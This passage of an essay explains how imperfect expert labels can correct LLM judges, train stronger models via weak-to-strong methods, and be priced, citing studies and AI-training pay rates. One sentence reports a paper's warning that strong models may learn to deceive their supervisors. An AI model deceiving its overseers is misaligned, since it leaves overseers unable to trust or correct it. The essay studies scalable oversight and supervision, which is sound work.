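Another option is to record the expert's answer first and let a program combine it with the model's, using weights fitted to past cases. Experts then don't have to combine the two answers in their heads, but those who know how the program works may exaggerate their confidence to sway the result. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

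### Correct many cheap labels with a few true ones

Less accurate labels can also help a developer measure how often a new model answers correctly. Suppose a second model, the judge, can score 10,000 answers cheaply, while experts with a reference standard can check only 400.

Using the judge's scores alone is risky. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that these scores can completely reverse a ranking of models. This can happen when several models answer yes-or-no questions and are all right wherever the judge is right. The best model also gets the most questions right where the judge is wrong, but the judge marks those answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. A judge that is wrong about only 5% of a model's answers can misstate that model's score by up to five percentage points in either direction, which is more than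 the gap between many leading models.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, uses the 400 true labels to correct the judge:

estimate = true score on the 400 + λ × (judge's score on the 10,000 − judge's score on the 400)

In the basic version, λ is 1. If experts find that 84% of the 400 answers are correct, while the judge passes 89% of the 400 and 88% of the 10,000, the estimate is 83%. The judge is five points too lenient, but this affects both of its scores, so it cancels out. The remaining one-point difference between them is a sign that the 400 answers happened to be slightly better than the rest.

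If the judge's scores are only weakly related to the truth, the basic version's estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. A better λ is roughly the slope of the line that predicts the true score from the judge's score. With a λ of 0.6, the estimate would be 83.4%.

Zhang and Martinez contrast this method with latent-class models. The method relies only on a properly drawn sample of true labels, so it remains valid whatever mistakes the judge makes, including shared ones. But every new application needs such a sample, and the method estimates an overall rate without identifying which answers are wrong. If the experts mislabel that sample, the correction will move the estimate towards their mistakes.

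### How many true labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited judge scores, n true labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

true labels used alone. Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ model's true score

With the judge, 400 true labels then give an estimate at most as precise as 800 would alone, so the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed. In the example, 400 labels alone give a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and the best possible judge of this kind would reduce it to 2.5.

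If a model gets 900 out of 1,000 answers right and a judge scores 100 of the 1,000 wrongly, the most favourable case is that the judge fails all 100 bad answers and makes its 100 mistakes by failing good ones. Half of the 200 answers it fails are then good, and each true label combined with the judge's scores is worth 1.8 true labels used without them. At the other extreme, a judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of true labels needed.

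A judge that misses all of the model's mistakes and makes some of its own reduces the number of true labels needed by at most 11%. Developers who use an older version of a model to judge a newer one may be close to this situation.

The theorem also requires that every answer be either right or wrong, that the true labels come from a random sample, and that the estimate be unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples. The judge's agreement equals its accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but it can be higher on a multiple-choice test, because the judge can choose the wrong option and still correctly fail a model that chose a different wrong one. So the condition can fail slightly even when the judge is less accurate than the model. This matters little in practice, because a more general version of the theorem allows the judge to make fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes 96% as many,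 the limit rises only from 2 to 2.08.

Dorner and colleagues measured the limit on two benchmarks and found that it was often well below two. With right-or-wrong scores, it exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker model. The savings increased when the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts, but stayed below a factor of two when the model under test was better than the judge.

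Savings can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more reliable than the model. Splitting the test by subject may also help if the judge is stronger in some subjects, though Dorner and colleagues found few subjects where this raised the savings above a factor of two.

The limit also applies to people, including the crowd workers Dorner and colleagues mention and specialists who are less accurate than the model. Suppose a hospital needs 400 biopsies from a random sample of patients to measure the accuracy of a model that is better than its radiologists. However many scans the radiologists read, the hospital will still need at least 200 biopsies for an equally precise estimate.

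The theorem leaves out any prior knowledge of how often the judge passes bad answers and fails good ones. An analyst who knew those rates exactly could work out the model's accuracy from the judge's scores alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both error rates in its estimate. But these rates can change from one model to the next, and a new model may make subtler mistakes than those the judge has been tested on.

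## Train on labels worse than the model's own answers

Labels from a less accurate expert can help find a model's mistakes or measure its accuracy. Training on them is riskier, because a wrong label pushes the model away from an answer it already had right. The harm depends mainly on whether the labeling errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

### What a wrong label does to the model

Suppose a model assigns probability p to the right answer to a yes-or-no question. With the usual loss function, a right label raises the log-odds of that answer in proportion to 1 − p, and a wrong label lowers them in proportion to p. If the model is 95% sure of the right answer, a wrong label therefore has 19 times as large an effect as a right one (0.95 versus 0.05).

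If a share q of the labels on many similar items are right, the average push is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

so training moves p towards q. Take labels that are 80% right, with random errors. The model's confidence falls from 95% to 80%, but its answers stay the same, because the right one is still the more probable. The damage is to the confidence, which matters to anyone who uses it to decide when an expert should overrule the model.

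Systematic errors can change the answers themselves. If most experts mistake an uncommon tumour for scar tissue, q is below one half for that tumour, and a model that used to recognize the tumour learns to call it scar tissue.

Random errors mostly slow training down, because it takes more labels for them to cancel out.

### Learning from mostly random labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random label error a network can tolerate. For every correctly labelled handwritten digit, they added up to 100 with random labels. With 100 added, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with about 10 if all the labels were random, yet the best network still read 91% of new digits correctly.

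Networks needed more data when the labels were noisier. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, or 22,000 labels in total. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed about 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in total.

Wrong labels could even favour one digit, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any other. But the errors depended only on which digit an image showed, not on how it was drawn, so the experiment did not test errors like those of an expert who misses one kind of tumour. The networks also started from random weights, so the experiment did not test whether wrong labels would make an already accurate model worse.

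### Strong models trained by weaker ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to the situation of a model that knows more than its raters. At OpenAI, they trained a small language model on true labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy) / (ceiling − labeller's accuracy)

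The student is the large model, and the ceiling is its accuracy when it trains on true labels instead. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no more accurate than its labeller, and a PGR of 1 means that the wrong labels did not reduce its accuracy.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak labellers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
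| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest labellers, up to about 40% when the two models were closer in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training first on the conversations without their labels |

The students nearly always beat their labellers, but the training may still have harmed them. Suppose the labeller is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%. The PGR is 50%, which is a success if the student couldn't do the task before. If the student was already right 80% of the time, training lowered its accuracy by 10 points. The largest models may have been close to this second case on many language tasks, since a prompt with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as training on true labels.

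Burns and colleagues list the poor result for preferences, the reward modelling task, as an open question. Random errors in the test labels can't explain it, because they would shrink both gaps in the formula by the same factor. When the labeller was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once, which suggests that the student was learning the labeller's mistakes. Training the student on the unlabelled conversations beforehand raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, so it may also have lacked a clear representation of what people prefer. Combining this step with stopping at the best moment brought the PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required true labels.

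The kind of error mattered as much as the number. When the researchers replaced the labeller's errors with the same number of random ones, students often did much better. In another test, they wrote the labeller's answer into each question, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero. With the confidence reward, the average had been about 80%, but it fell to about 5% when the questions included the labeller's answers. Burns and colleagues warn that their main results could be too optimistic about human labels, because models that have read a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting what an expert will say.

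### Later tests of the harm claim

Theoretical work has since explained why a labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student learns. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe two sets of labels that each have an average squared error of 5. A student has an error of 3 when trained on one set and 6 when trained on the other. In the better case, the labels' largest errors have a form that the student can't represent, so it filters them out. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies, although some true labels can. Their proofs cover only linear learners. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes, by a different argument, that within its framework training on biased labels does not in general lead to the right answer.

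The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to improve reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the answer key. Earlier studies had reported that even a key full of wrong answers did little damage. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) rechecked one of these keys and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. Some were valid alternative answers, and others were in a format the checking program had failed to recognize.

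After they removed those items, a model trained on the wrong answers scored 8% to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when each had several. The wrong answers had come from the untrained model, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

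Random numbers in the answer key did more harm, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting accuracy. This is consistent with the results on handwritten digits, because correct answers were no longer the most common ones in the key and averaging could not recover them. A network trained from scratch on such labels only fails to learn, but a capable model can lose accuracy it already had.

Real answer keys are rarely entirely wrong. In the same study, wrong answers to 10% of the problems lowered performance by about 1.5%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that most models trained with up to 30% wrong answers performed nearly as well as they did with a fully correct key. One exception was a Llama model, which learned wrong answers to mathematics problems nearly as fast as right ones. Zhu and Kang insist that no level of error is safe. The two findings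 may be compatible, since the errors could cause a small but measurable loss.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples of questions translated into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Algorithms designed to tolerate wrong labels didn't reliably close the gap. Human errors can therefore lower a model's scores substantially, but the experiment doesn't show that the models ended up worse than they had started.

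### Drop, replace, soften or adjudicate

Someone who already has such labels can decide what to do with each one that contradicts the model. In the earlier example, a model is 98% sure of 900 answers and 70% sure of another 100, and an expert is right 80% of the time. If the expert has labelled all 1,000 items and their errors are independent of the model's, the expert contradicts about 190 of the 900 confident answers.

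| What happens to those 190 labels | Labels in the training set | Share correct | The model's 18 confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1,000 | 80% | 14 have the right label, 4 repeat the mistake |
| Drop them | 810 | 97% | 14 disappear, 4 repeat the mistake |
| Replace them with the model's answers | 1,000 | 96% | All 18 repeat the mistake |
| Send them to a reliable adjudicator | 1,000 | 98% | 14 have the right label, 4 repeat the mistake |

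Dropping the labels is easy and removes most of the errors. But it also removes every label that could have corrected a confident mistake, because the remaining labels on the 900 items all match the model's answers. For example, if the model confidently mistakes a rare tumour for scar tissue and the experts label it correctly, the filter deletes the experts' labels. If the developer filters the test set in the same way, the model will score 100% on its confident answers.

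Filtering can also leave mostly easy items, because cleaning methods often have trouble telling mislabelled items from hard ones, as Rolnick and colleagues note. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than untrained models, and sometimes did slightly worse. A common filter keeps the items on which the model's loss is small, meaning those whose labels the model already rates as likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) cautions that such items aren't necessarily the useful ones in reinforcement learning.

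Some methods aim to use a better signal than the model's answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) builds on evidence that a model's internal activity can reflect the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model is trained on an outside label only when a classifier predicts that the model can't answer the question. The paper warns that this classifier may not be robust if strong models learn to deceive their supervisors.

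Replacing a label with the model's answer keeps the item in the training set, and in the experiment by Nahum and colleagues it worked better than dropping the item. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no outside labels. Training on labels derived from the model itself worked as well as training on true labels on two benchmarks, and better than training on human preference labels on a third. But replacement turns the model's confident mistakes into training data, and repeating the process can make this worse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer eventually lowered its performance. Where people's judgement defines the right answer, replacement also substitutes the model's taste for theirs.

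Softening means training on a probability instead of a yes or no. In the example, the model is right in about 92% of the disputes over its confident answers, so the label becomes 92% for the model's answer and 8% for the expert's. Where the model was only 70% sure, the expert's answer gets 63%. This uses both opinions, but the probabilities have to be accurate. If the model's confident answers were right only 90% of the time, the label should give them 69%, and a label of 92% would train the model to give the expert's answer too little weight.

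In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared many such rules on chat preferences, using labels from a small model. Two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. A longer procedure that included sharply discounting disagreements scored 0.93. Estimating how the labeller's error rate varied between items, and softening the labels accordingly, scored 0.78. Keeping only the half of the labels that best fitted the student's internal representations scored 0.75.

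These scores don't show which rule a buyer of expert labels should choose. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against true labels, which someone with only doubtful labels can't do. How well the rules worked also depended on the task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second-best method recovered 75% of the gap in mathematics but made results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own answers, which were much weaker in coding. When the researchers tried the softening rule on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain could have been due to chance.

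Of these choices, only adjudication can add evidence that neither the expert nor the model had, but it is also the most expensive. In the example, an adjudicator would review about 13 disputes over the model's confident answers for each one in which the expert was right. The expert is right in 24 of the 38 disputes over the less certain answers, so an adjudicator with a small budget would find more of the model's mistakes there. A random sample of the confident disputes is still worth reviewing to check whether the model's 98% is accurate.

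The developer should try the most promising rule on a copy of the model and test that copy on a random set of items with true labels. The original model must be tested on the same items, because training with the rule can give better results than training on the raw labels and still make the model less accurate than it was before.

### Improve the labels first

Better labels reduce the need for any of these rules. A panel's majority vote can be more accurate than the model even if each rater is less accurate, as long as the raters don't make the same mistakes.

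More time doesn't always help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing a short piece of code and still missed many errors. The researchers attributed this mostly to reviews with too few comments, then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Narrower questions may help more. Raters agreed more about a review's quality when they had a description of the bug it should have found, though that doesn't prove they were more accurate.

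The study focused on CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded each one. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than contractors did working alone. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported far more trivial or non-existent problems than people did. Reviews that listed more problems included more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working alone.

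McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, 24% of second raters who read its criticism lowered the grade substantially. Second raters who saw no criticism gave "flawless" answers such a low grade 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the criticism helped raters find flaws, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out as suspicious. Some raters may also have lowered the grade for a problem that wasn't real.

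The study also did not test whether a chatbot trained on the assisted labels would be better. Its authors warn that critics can remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which are the kind of error a model learns most readily in training. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested training the strong model to write critiques for the weak labeller. This was one of the four methods they tuned by hand, none of which recovered more than 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The labeller was a small model, so a human expert might make better use of the critiques.

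### Labels given after seeing the model's view

In the CriticGPT study, the assisted contractors began with a form that already contained the critic's comments. They often deleted some comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. Such a label is partly the model's output, so its agreement with the model is weaker evidence that the model is right.

In the earlier example, the model is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, and their 260 disagreements in 1,000 cases include 80 of the model's 100 mistakes. Now suppose the expert sees the model's answer first and adopts it in half of the disagreements where the model is right and half of those where it is wrong. The accuracy of the expert's labels rises from 80% to 85%, but the remaining disagreements include only 40 of the model's mistakes, down from 80. The expert's labels now match the model's wrong answers in the other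 40 cases, so a filter based on disagreement will miss them.

When the expert defers to the model like this, their agreement is also weaker evidence that the model is right. The model is right in 93% of the cases where they agree, down from 97%. An analyst who knew that the labels were 85% accurate and assumed independent errors would calculate this figure as 98%.

The expert should therefore record a label before seeing the model's answer or its criticism, and record any revision separately. The revised label may be better for training, but only the original is independent evidence of the model's accuracy.

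## Decide what expert feedback to buy and at what price

A label is worth buying if it improves decisions by more than it costs. The decision may be how to treat one patient or which model to release. If the buyer would have decided the same way without the label, the money was wasted, even if the label was correct.

### What one label is worth

Suppose a right answer to a yes-or-no question is worth $200 more than a wrong one. An expert is right 80% of the time, and the expert's errors are independent of the model's. If the model is 70% sure, the expert's answer should be used whenever the two disagree. One label then raises the chance of a right decision from 70% to 80%, which is worth $20 (10% of $200). If the model is 95% sure, its answer should stand even if one expert disagrees, so the label is worth nothing.

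If the expert is right with probability p and the model's confidence is c, one label is worth

value = stake × (p − c)

when p is larger than c, and nothing otherwise.

Three experts can overturn an answer the model is 95% sure of only if they all reject it, which happens on 3.3% of such items. Overturning the answer corrects a mistake on 2.56% of all such items and introduces one on 0.76%, so the three labels raise accuracy by 1.8 points and are worth $3.60 together.

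An expert who earns $105 an hour and gives ten labels an hour costs $10.50 a label.

| Model's confidence | Labels bought | Chance of a right decision | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 80.0% | $20.00 | $10.50 |
| 70% | 2 | 86.4% | $32.80 | $21.00 |
| 70% | 3 | 89.6% | $39.20 | $31.50 |
| 95% | 1 | 95.0% | $0 | $10.50 |
| 95% | 3 | 96.8% | $3.60 | $31.50 |

At this price, one label is worth buying if the model is less than about 75% sure. When the model is 70% sure, a second label adds $12.80 of value and a third adds only $6.40, so two is the best number to buy if they must all be ordered at once. It costs less to wait for the first label and order a second only if the expert disagrees with the model, because one more label can't change the decision if they agree. They disagree 38% of the time, and the second label is then worth about $34.

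Ordering one label at a time also saves money when the model is 95% sure, because the buyer can stop as soon as an expert agrees with the model. The average cost falls to about $14, still far more than $3.60. Even an expert who was never wrong would be worth only $10 in these cases, since the model needs correcting 5% of the time.

These sums assume that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose that missing a cancer costs $10,000, sending a healthy patient for more tests costs $500, and the model gives each patient in a group a 95% chance of being healthy. Clearing them all costs an average of $500 per patient, and testing them all costs $475. Following one 80% accurate expert lowers the average to $195, so each label is worth $280. A label helps most when the choice between clearing and testing is close, as it is here, even if the diagnosis is fairly certain.

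### What experts charged in late 2026

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists to train and test models for AI developers, has given several figures for its average hourly pay. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, drawing on New York Times reporting, puts it at about $105. The Swedish site Dagens PS found $111 on Mercor's page for experts, and reports that the chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company it was about $125. The averages may cover different months or jobs.

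The New York Times reported that Mercor's network has about 30,000 contractors, who together receive more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $133 a day each, or about nine hours of work a week at $105 an hour, so this is probably not a full-time job for most of them.

Developers pay more than the experts receive. The Turkish news site Bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue at about $2 billion a year as of June 2026. Payments to experts of $4 million a day come to about $1.5 billion a year, so developers may be paying over a third more than the experts earn. At that markup, the $10.50 label would cost the developer about $14.

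Individual listings go much higher than the averages. Al Bayan reports $350 an hour for a psychiatrist at Mercor, and $300 to $500 for management consultants and investment bankers at its competitor Surge AI. Some Surge AI listings for venture capital partners reached $1,000. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers up to $400 and condensed matter physics specialists $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

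General work pays far less. AI trainers earn an average of $31 an hour and simple tasks pay $12 to $25, according to job-site data compiled by Mercor and cited by Dagens PS. Pay also varies by language and country. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

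*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares advertised rates across platforms. On December 4, 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in each field. Only the first row is limited to roles open to US residents.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance together | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) |
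| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Differences this large can change which labels are worth buying. At $300 an hour and ten labels an hour, a label costs $30, more than the $20 it is worth when the model is 70% sure. At $24 an hour, a label costs $2.40, and ordering up to three labels one at a time would barely pay for itself even when the model is 95% sure.

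That comparison assumes the experts are equally accurate at both prices. If the $300 expert is right 90% of the time, the label is worth $40 where the model is 70% sure, and the buyer gains $10 after paying for it. With the 80% accurate expert at $105 an hour, the buyer gains $9.50, so the two are about equally good value. The rate card doesn't list accuracy, and fields this broad may include senior surgeons on one platform and medical clerks on another. A buyer has to measure accuracy on items with known answers.

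### Advertised pay and earned pay

A listing gives a rate but doesn't guarantee any hours. Mercor describes its *American English Professional Voice Actor* listing as "not a specific job opening" and keeps it up whether or not a project is running. Counting such listings is therefore a poor way to measure demand.

Some experts do earn what the listings suggest. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who makes as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours at her regular job. Others run out of work. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist whose paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. The client had shortened the time allowed for each task and tripled the number of people on the project. She wasn't paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

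Pay for the same work can also fall. Infobae reports that a designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta, and that days after the project ended, the same work returned under another name at $16. Scale AI and other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, though they deny breaking the law. The judge had not given final approval by November 17.

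These conditions can affect the labels the buyer gets. If the platform withholds pay for tasks that take too long, raters have a reason to guess on the hard ones, which are often where a label is most useful. Raters may also save time by asking a chatbot. A Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In such cases, the buyer has paid for an expert label that came from another model, or even from the model being evaluated.

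### Why prices are high while models improve

An expert's hourly rate depends largely on what they could earn doing other work. One doctor told Fast Company that Mercor pays him about the same per hour as his medical work. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* attributes the high rates to a shortage of expert evaluators. If doctors' labels became useless, doctors still wouldn't work for $20 an hour, but buyers would order fewer hours. The amount buyers order is therefore better evidence of what labels are worth to them than the hourly rate.

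Buyers seem to be ordering more expert work. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from late 2025, put Mercor's payments to experts at over $1.5 million a day. They have since risen to over $4 million a day. According to ABC17 News, an analyst at the data company PitchBook values the whole market at $17 billion or more. This spending shows that developers expect expert work to help. They could be wrong, since they compete with one another and may find it safer to buy too much than too little.

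What they buy has also changed. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, Foody distinguished between examples for a model to learn from and ways to measure whether it has succeeded. He considers the measures more valuable because a model can attempt a problem many times, receive a score for each attempt and learn from the scores. A typical measure is a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points.

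A rubric costs more than a single verdict but much less per answer. If an expert at $105 an hour spends two hours writing a rubric and a program applies it to 1,000 answers, the expert's time costs 21 cents per answer. Separate expert verdicts on all 1,000 answers would cost $10,500, or $10.50 per answer.

Writing a realistic task also takes time. The social worker in Florida belongs to a team of 40 that invents cases, with interview notes, school records and a medical report, and asks a model to write an assessment. Another team reviews the answers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer research questions. Each question took about two hours, so each answer cost about $200, roughly 20 times as much as the verdict in the example.

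The formula for a single label doesn't apply to writing tests. An expert who is less accurate than the model overall can still write a good test, because the expert chooses the case, can take hours over it and can look up the answer. One test can also affect many decisions. If a model answers ten million questions a year, makes a certain mistake on one in 100,000 of them, and each wrong answer costs $200, correcting that mistake is worth $20,000 a year. Foody made a similar argument for paying poets $150 an hour, because a model can apply what they teach it for billions of users.

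### The rising cost of finding a mistake

Developers pay experts to find problems that their models get wrong, and such problems become harder to find as the models improve. According to Dagens PS, the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but when he gives one to the latest version of ChatGPT, he has the answer half an hour later.

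A problem that takes four hours to write at $105 an hour costs $420. Finding each failure then costs $840 if the model fails half of the problems, and $4,200 if it fails one in ten. Spending on experts can therefore rise because models have improved, even if hourly pay stays the same. Foody predicted in 2025 that within two or three years, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake in a model's answers. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing Foody, expected this much sooner.

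The buyer also pays for apparent model failures that are the expert's mistakes. These make up a larger share of the failures as the model improves, even if the experts are as accurate as before. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 questions had wrong official answers. When the model solved 80% of the sound questions, those 50 made up about 21% of its apparent failures. If it solves 99% of the sound questions, it appears to fail only about 60 questions in total, and 84% of those have a wrong official answer.

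A buyer who pays a bonus for each failure should therefore pay it only after someone has checked the official answer against independent evidence. A rubric needs the same check, because a wrong criterion shifts all 1,000 scores in the same direction.

### Fields where experts still lead

Some buyers still want verdicts because the expert knows better than the model. In the study by Alarifi and colleagues, for example, radiologists read mammograms more accurately than a general chatbot. Foody says that in law, the right approach to many questions exists only in lawyers' heads, so models have had no text to learn it from.

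Often nobody has checked whether the model or the expert is more accurate. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public benchmarks with a list of 923 US occupations and finds that only 208 have even one task with at least five test prompts. Mercor sells the work of filling such gaps. The map leaves out private tests and doesn't show that models are bad at the untested jobs. Still, it supports buying enough expert work to measure a model in a new field before deciding whether to buy more.

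An expert may not stay ahead of the model for long. Al Bayan reports that projects in a specialty shrink once the model has learned the skill well enough. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said that within a few weeks the model needed her expertise less. Short projects may also help explain the high hourly rates, because professionals with other options will want more money for work that could stop at any time.

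### How long demand will last

Foody expects demand for experts to last. He told Fast Company that in ten years most jobs will consist largely of training AI agents, and that developers already want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. In the interview with Cowen, he predicted that models would quickly learn to do 50% or 75% of what experts do but struggle with the last 25% for "a very long time".

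He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no measurement to support the 25%. His better argument is that a company that pays an analyst to repeat an analysis every few weeks could instead pay the analyst once to teach it to a model, and could then afford to have models taught many more kinds of work. That might keep experts busy for a long time, though it would require a constant supply of skills that models lack. Recruiters quoted by Al Bayan predict, more modestly, that reviewing AI output will become a normal part of most office jobs.

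Economists in the same report expect developers to need fewer human experts as models improve. Arno Solin, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University in Finland, told the broadcaster Yle that he wouldn't recommend a career in data labelling. He was commenting on a story about general labelling work in Swedish, so his advice applies less to doctors and lawyers. Longreads, introducing a feature on data workers, argues that any job lasts only until machines can imitate it, and that people, who need years to acquire a skill, will eventually have none left to sell.

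Both sides could be right for a while, since demand for each skill can be brief even as total demand grows. If developers start 100 projects a month and each lasts six months, 600 are running at once. If models learn faster and projects last three months, developers have to start 200 a month to keep 600 running. Mercor's recent growth suggests that new projects have more than made up for those that ended. We can't tell from revenue how many teachable skills remain, and a count of projects started and finished in each field would be much better evidence.

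A buyer can avoid relying on either forecast by buying feedback in small batches. After each batch, the buyer tests the model on items with true labels that were held out from training, and stops when the improvement from a new batch is no longer worth its price.

### What to buy

An expert's label on a factual question is worth buying only if the amount at stake, multiplied by the expert's lead in accuracy over the model, is greater than the price. That lead should be calculated from the expert's accuracy on items where the model is unsure, which may be much lower than the expert's average. A trial on 100 such items with a reference standard would measure this accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The experts should answer before they see the model's answer and have time to look at evidence that the model didn't use.

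When the model is more accurate than the expert, it is usually better to buy a few careful reviews than many quick ones. For the price of 40 quick labels, a buyer can get four hours of a specialist's time to settle a dispute that affects many later decisions.

When the target is a group's own opinion, the buyer still needs that group's judgements even after a model predicts them well, because only its members can show that their views have changed. The buyer should choose raters because they belong to the group, not for their credentials. If the aim is to write poems that ordinary readers enjoy, a poet at $150 an hour can only guess what those readers will like. One judgement from each of 100 readers costs about $103, at $31 an hour and 30 judgements an hour. If the aim is to satisfy poets, the buyer needs poets' judgements instead. Once a model predicts the group well, a small random sample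 every few months may be enough to detect a change in taste.

New measurements, such as biopsies and experiments, can correct a model no matter how confident it is. For a single decision, a perfect measurement is worth at most the stake times the chance that the model is wrong. On a $200 decision, that is $60 if the model is 70% sure and $10 if it is 95% sure. Few biopsies or experiments are that cheap, so measuring every item only makes sense when the stakes are much higher.

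Measuring a random sample can still be a good investment, because the result affects every decision the model makes. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models for 100,000 decisions, and getting each one right is worth $200. Running a definitive test on 400 patients at $500 each costs $200,000. If there is a 50% chance that the results lead the hospital to switch to a model that is right five percentage points more often, the sample is worth about $500,000. Some tests also harm patients, and no financial gain justifies an unnecessary biopsy. The hospital could use follow-up or a safer scan instead.

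It is worth paying a legally responsible person to sign off on a model's answers, even if they never change one. A hospital may need a doctor's signature on a prescription however accurate the model is, and the patient needs someone to hold responsible if the prescription was wrong. Advertised rates for AI training are a poor guide to the price, because a person who grades answers for a developer doesn't take responsibility for a patient. The price should cover that liability and enough time for a real review. At $350 an hour, a doctor's review costs about $12 a case if it takes two minutes and about $58 if it takes ten.

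The doctor's signature shouldn't count as an independent label, because the doctor has seen the model's answer. The doctor may also overrule the model when it was right. The hospital can therefore ask for a reason for each change and pay for a further review of those where a mistake would be serious.
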